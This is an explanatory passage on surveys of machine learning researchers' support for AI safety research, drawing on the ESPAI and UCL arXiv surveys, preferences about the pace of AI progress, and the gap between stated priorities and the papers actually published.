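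Familiarity with AI safety also seems to affect concern about catastrophe and support for safety research differently. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, the people least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. In the 2019 survey, familiarity was only weakly linked to wanting more safety research. That link would probably be stronger if wanting more research mainly reflected concern about catastrophe.

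### Alignment and the speed of progress

The 2023 ESPAI lets us separate support for safety research from several other views. It asked about Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives. Of those who answered, 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today.

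Those answers are compatible. A researcher may believe that a problem will matter a great deal but that current systems differ too much from future ones for early work on it to help. The same researcher could still want more safety research on current systems.

Wanting more safety research is also different from wanting AI progress to slow down. Respondents chose the rate of global progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Grace and colleagues give these results:

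| Preferred rate | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

About 38% of respondents preferred faster progress and 35% preferred slower progress. Since 70% wanted more safety research, roughly half or more of that group must have been content with the current speed or wanted to go faster, even if everyone who preferred slower progress also wanted more safety research.

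About 55% of respondents also said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. But 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, 79% thought the same about the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A researcher could want safety research because of any of these harms.

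### What worries AI researchers most

Questions that mention extinction may lead people to think about it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued that the framing of ESPAI's questions promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions.

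O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London tried a more open approach. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024. The team reported a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, and analyzed 4,260 completed questionnaires. About three-quarters of these respondents worked at universities or research organizations.

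One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents wrote their own answers, and the team sorted 3,718 of them by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%), compared with 3.4% for existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks in AI safety.

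The 3.4% and the 68% are compatible because the two questions measure different things. Someone whose greatest worry is misinformation can also want more safety research, and can even think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, because they may worry more about a likely harm than about a worse but improbable one.

Asking for a single worry also makes every percentage small. The most common answer reached about 11%. Even when people can choose several risks, their choices spread widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three areas of risk that concerned them most from a list of 24. The top choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%.

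Other categories in the London survey overlap with safety research. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0% of answers, poor performance (including false statements and lack of robustness) for another 4.0%, and "black box" systems that nobody can explain for 3.8%. These correspond closely to the three examples in the 2019 definition. Together they cover up to 12% of answers, or less if some answers appear in more than one category. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories, acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because more people worried about control or alignment.

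The sample also differed, since it included people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study AI, as well as machine learning specialists. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond. The answers date from mid-2024, and researchers' worries may have changed since.

Most of these researchers were optimistic about AI overall. About 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. Researchers can therefore support safety research without having a negative view of AI.

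### Stated support and conduct

A researcher can say that safety research deserves more priority without giving up another project to work on it. According to *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, a 2022 online essay about how machine learning research works, "Safety and value alignment are generally toxic words, currently." Its writers thought that "safety" was becoming more acceptable because it was associated with respectable topics such as adversarial robustness and reliability. In their experience, researchers often derided discussions of superintelligence as science fiction.

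A reader pointed out that this seemed to conflict with the 2016 survey, in which many researchers said Russell's argument pointed to an important problem. The reader asked whether opinion had changed or the survey had failed to capture researchers' real views, perhaps because people tend to agree with survey statements.

One of the writers replied that the remark drew mainly on a co-author's years in the field. The writer argued that surveys do not always capture how people feel about a research area or the people working in it. Calling a problem important is also different from thinking that researchers should work on it now, and over 60% of the 2016 respondents had rated Russell's problem a low priority at the time.

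The 2023 answers on alignment support that last distinction. But one person's experience is weak evidence about a field of many thousands. The answers on priority are also harder to dismiss, because respondents were asked about research and not just about whether a problem matters. Both accounts could be right. Researchers may have wanted more work on robustness and interpretability while disliking the label "safety" or the ideas they associated with it. The 2019 definition emphasized the topics that the essay called respectable.

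Publication records measure conduct more directly. By the 2026 count, only nine papers at the three conferences in 2019 were about safety, the same year that 68% of respondents wanted it prioritized more. This gap doesn't show that the respondents were insincere, because the count uses a narrower definition of safety than the survey, and the priority question was about what industry, academia and governments should do, not what respondents would do themselves. Researchers also choose topics partly based on what funders, employers and reviewers will support.

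Since then, many researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations have taken up the subject. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organization or funder on the compilers' list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers they could check had one, or about 16%. The check misses some links, but that can't explain such a large fall. Growth in outside research is what one would expect if the stated support was real, but new funding or commercial demand for more reliable products could also have caused it.

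Among respondents the 2019 team asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organization decided to work on them. Those answers were also hypothetical, but they give some idea of how strongly people felt. The survey had no similar question about personal action on safety research, such as whether respondents would move some of their own time to it.

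### A recurring majority with few opponents

The result is still informative because respondents did not approve of everything the surveys asked about. They split almost evenly over the speed of AI progress in 2023. In 2019, about a third opposed pre-publication review, but only about 5% wanted less safety research. Majorities similar to the one in 2019 wanted more safety research in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which had mostly different respondents and used a definition that explicitly included existential risk.

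The vagueness of the question probably helps explain this agreement, since people worried about faulty products, misinformation or extinction could all answer "more". The broad agreement is useful to funders and conference organizers because it suggests that few machine learning researchers would object in principle to expanding safety research, even if they disagreed about which projects to support or where the money should come from.

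In the 2023 survey, three in ten of the people who answered the question about prioritizing AI safety research did not choose "more" or "much more". Pillay (2024) overstates the agreement in TIME, citing that survey to say that AI researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research".
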